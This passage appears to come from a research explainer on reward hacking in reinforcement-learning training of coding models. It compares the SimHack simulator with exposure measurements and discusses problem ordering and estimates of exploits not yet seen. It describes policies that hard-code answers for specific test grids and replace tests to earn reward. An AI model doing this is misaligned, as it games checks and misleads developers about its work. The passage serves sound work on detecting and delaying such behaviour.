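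| Way of predicting onset | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

If the true median onset were step 100, an error of 11.3% would put the prediction about 11 steps off. The simulation predicts the median onset better than real runs do because onset varies a great deal between runs of the same recipe, which makes the median of five runs a poor predictor of the median of another five. The simulator can average out this variation over 100 attempts.

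Both methods had an error of exactly zero for one recipe, which used a lower learning rate. This is presumably because neither the real nor the simulated runs reached onset, in which case Deng and colleagues record the last step. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for five real runs. A developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over may also care more about unusually early onsets than about the median. The simulator had almost no advantage when Deng and colleagues scored predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs had reached onset, with a loss of 0.079 compared with 0.083 for the five real runs.

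The ten small runs took about 133 processor-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the 4B model, and the simulations took almost no computing time. But the simulator needs starting probabilities for each problem. Deng and colleagues estimated these from 1,024 rollouts on each of the 992 problems, about a million in total, or as many as in 20 training runs of 200 steps. Developers can reuse the estimates for every recipe that starts from the same model, so simulation is worthwhile mainly when they have many recipes to compare.

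### More rollouts and different problem orders

Deng and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per problem between 16 and 64 and found that using more could make hacking start at an earlier step. With 16 problems per step, 64 rollouts per problem give 1,024 rollouts per step instead of 256, so an exploit with a base rate of 0.09% would appear on average 0.92 times per step instead of 0.23. But each step then uses four times as many rollouts, so if hacking began after half as many steps, the policy would still have generated twice as many rollouts by then. A developer with a fixed computing budget should therefore compare the number of rollouts before onset as well as the number of steps.

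The order of the training problems affects when hacking takes over, even when the set of problems stays the same. Training on easy problems first led to earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues designed orders by hand, simulated them and chose four that looked promising. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these four orders than with four standard ones. Before onset, models trained with the chosen orders also solved 4.7% more problems honestly.

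The 96.6% does not isolate the simulator's contribution, because the hand-made orders were already meant to delay hacking, and Deng and colleagues do not report real runs with the designs that the simulator ranked lower. The four standard orders were a random one, the easy-first one, one that placed the problems with the most hacking first, and one that placed them last. The gain over the random order alone could be larger or smaller. Across all eight orders, the simulated and real onset of hacking had a rank correlation of 0.79, which is better evidence that the simulator can help choose an order.

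Deng and colleagues also used b to identify the problems from which hacking spreads most readily. The top-ranked problem was about colouring a grid, and the model's program for it returned the right answers for three specific grids and 0 for all others. In the runs with visible example tests, most programs that passed only the examples were at first ordinary incorrect solutions. Clear hard-coding was much rarer, but it eventually dominated. This resembles EleutherAI's finding that accidental exploits come first and deliberate ones later, although here the evidence comes from reinforcement learning. The most frequent early exploit may therefore be a poor guide to the one that training will amplify.

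### Why a higher hacking rate can lead to a later onset

Deng and colleagues compared runs with different models and recipes, and found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate can take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, who compared exploits within a run and found that exposure at the start predicted which exploit would take hold first.

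Suppose an exploit reaches onset after being rewarded a certain number of times, and this number depends on the recipe. In one run, the number is 100, and two exploits start at 0.5 and 0.1 rewards per step. If these rates stayed constant, the more common exploit would reach onset at step 200 and the other at step 1,000. In a second run, a higher learning rate reduces the number to 30, and the exploits start at 0.3 and 0.06 rewards per step. At constant rates, they would reach onset at steps 100 and 500. Within each run, the exploit that is rewarded more often reaches onset first, but the second run reaches onset sooner than the first even though it starts with less hacking.

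All exploits within a run share the same learning rate, problems and competition from honest solutions, so these factors mostly cancel out in comparisons between exploits, but not in comparisons between training recipes. The main runs of Lyu and colleagues shared one set of training settings, so exposure could also predict when exploits began, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between exposure and onset step.

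The studies also measure different quantities. Exposure includes the chance that the verifier accepts the exploit. The hacking rate in *SimHack* includes some failed attempts to replace the tests, which earn no reward for passing. It also includes correct programs that replace the tests anyway, though they would have earned the reward without doing so. Two policies with the same hacking rate can therefore differ in how many exploits training reinforces because of the loophole.

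A developer deciding which known loophole to close first can measure exposure. Lyu and colleagues did this with 4,000 rollouts, about 5% of the number in one of their training runs, plus an audit of the judge. *SimHack* is more useful for choosing between recipes or deciding when to stop, but it treats all hacks as one category, so it doesn't predict which exploit will dominate. Its equations allow for more categories, so in principle it could track several exploits separately, though Deng and colleagues did not test this.

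### Exploits nobody has listed

Both approaches require researchers to specify the exploit in advance. Lyu and colleagues measured 14 known answer patterns and acknowledge that larger policies may find others. Deng and colleagues studied two loopholes they had deliberately left open. EleutherAI likewise warns that a precise estimate for one class of hack offers little reassurance if the model can find another, more probable one.

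Automated searches can extend the list. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated techniques to elicit more than 1,300 unexpected patterns of behaviour from language models. A similar search in a coding environment might find exploits that its developers had not thought of, but it would not show how often a policy produces them on the training prompts.

A stricter verifier can also reveal exploits without a list, because a reviewer can examine any program that passes the training tests but fails a larger hidden set. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, then puts the combined probability of all kinds of exploit not yet seen at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the sample size. If 10,000 rollouts contain five kinds of exploit that appear once each, the unseen kinds together occur in about 0.05% of rollouts, or one exploit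 every eight steps at 256 rollouts per step.

This estimate covers only exploits that the stricter verifier can catch, and it applies only to the policy at the time the developer sampled it. A policy that has learned one exploit may begin to try others that it never produced at the start, so a developer would have to repeat the check during training. In EleutherAI's earlier fine-tuning experiment, for example, two models showed some ability to find "mock functionality replacement" only after practising other exploits.
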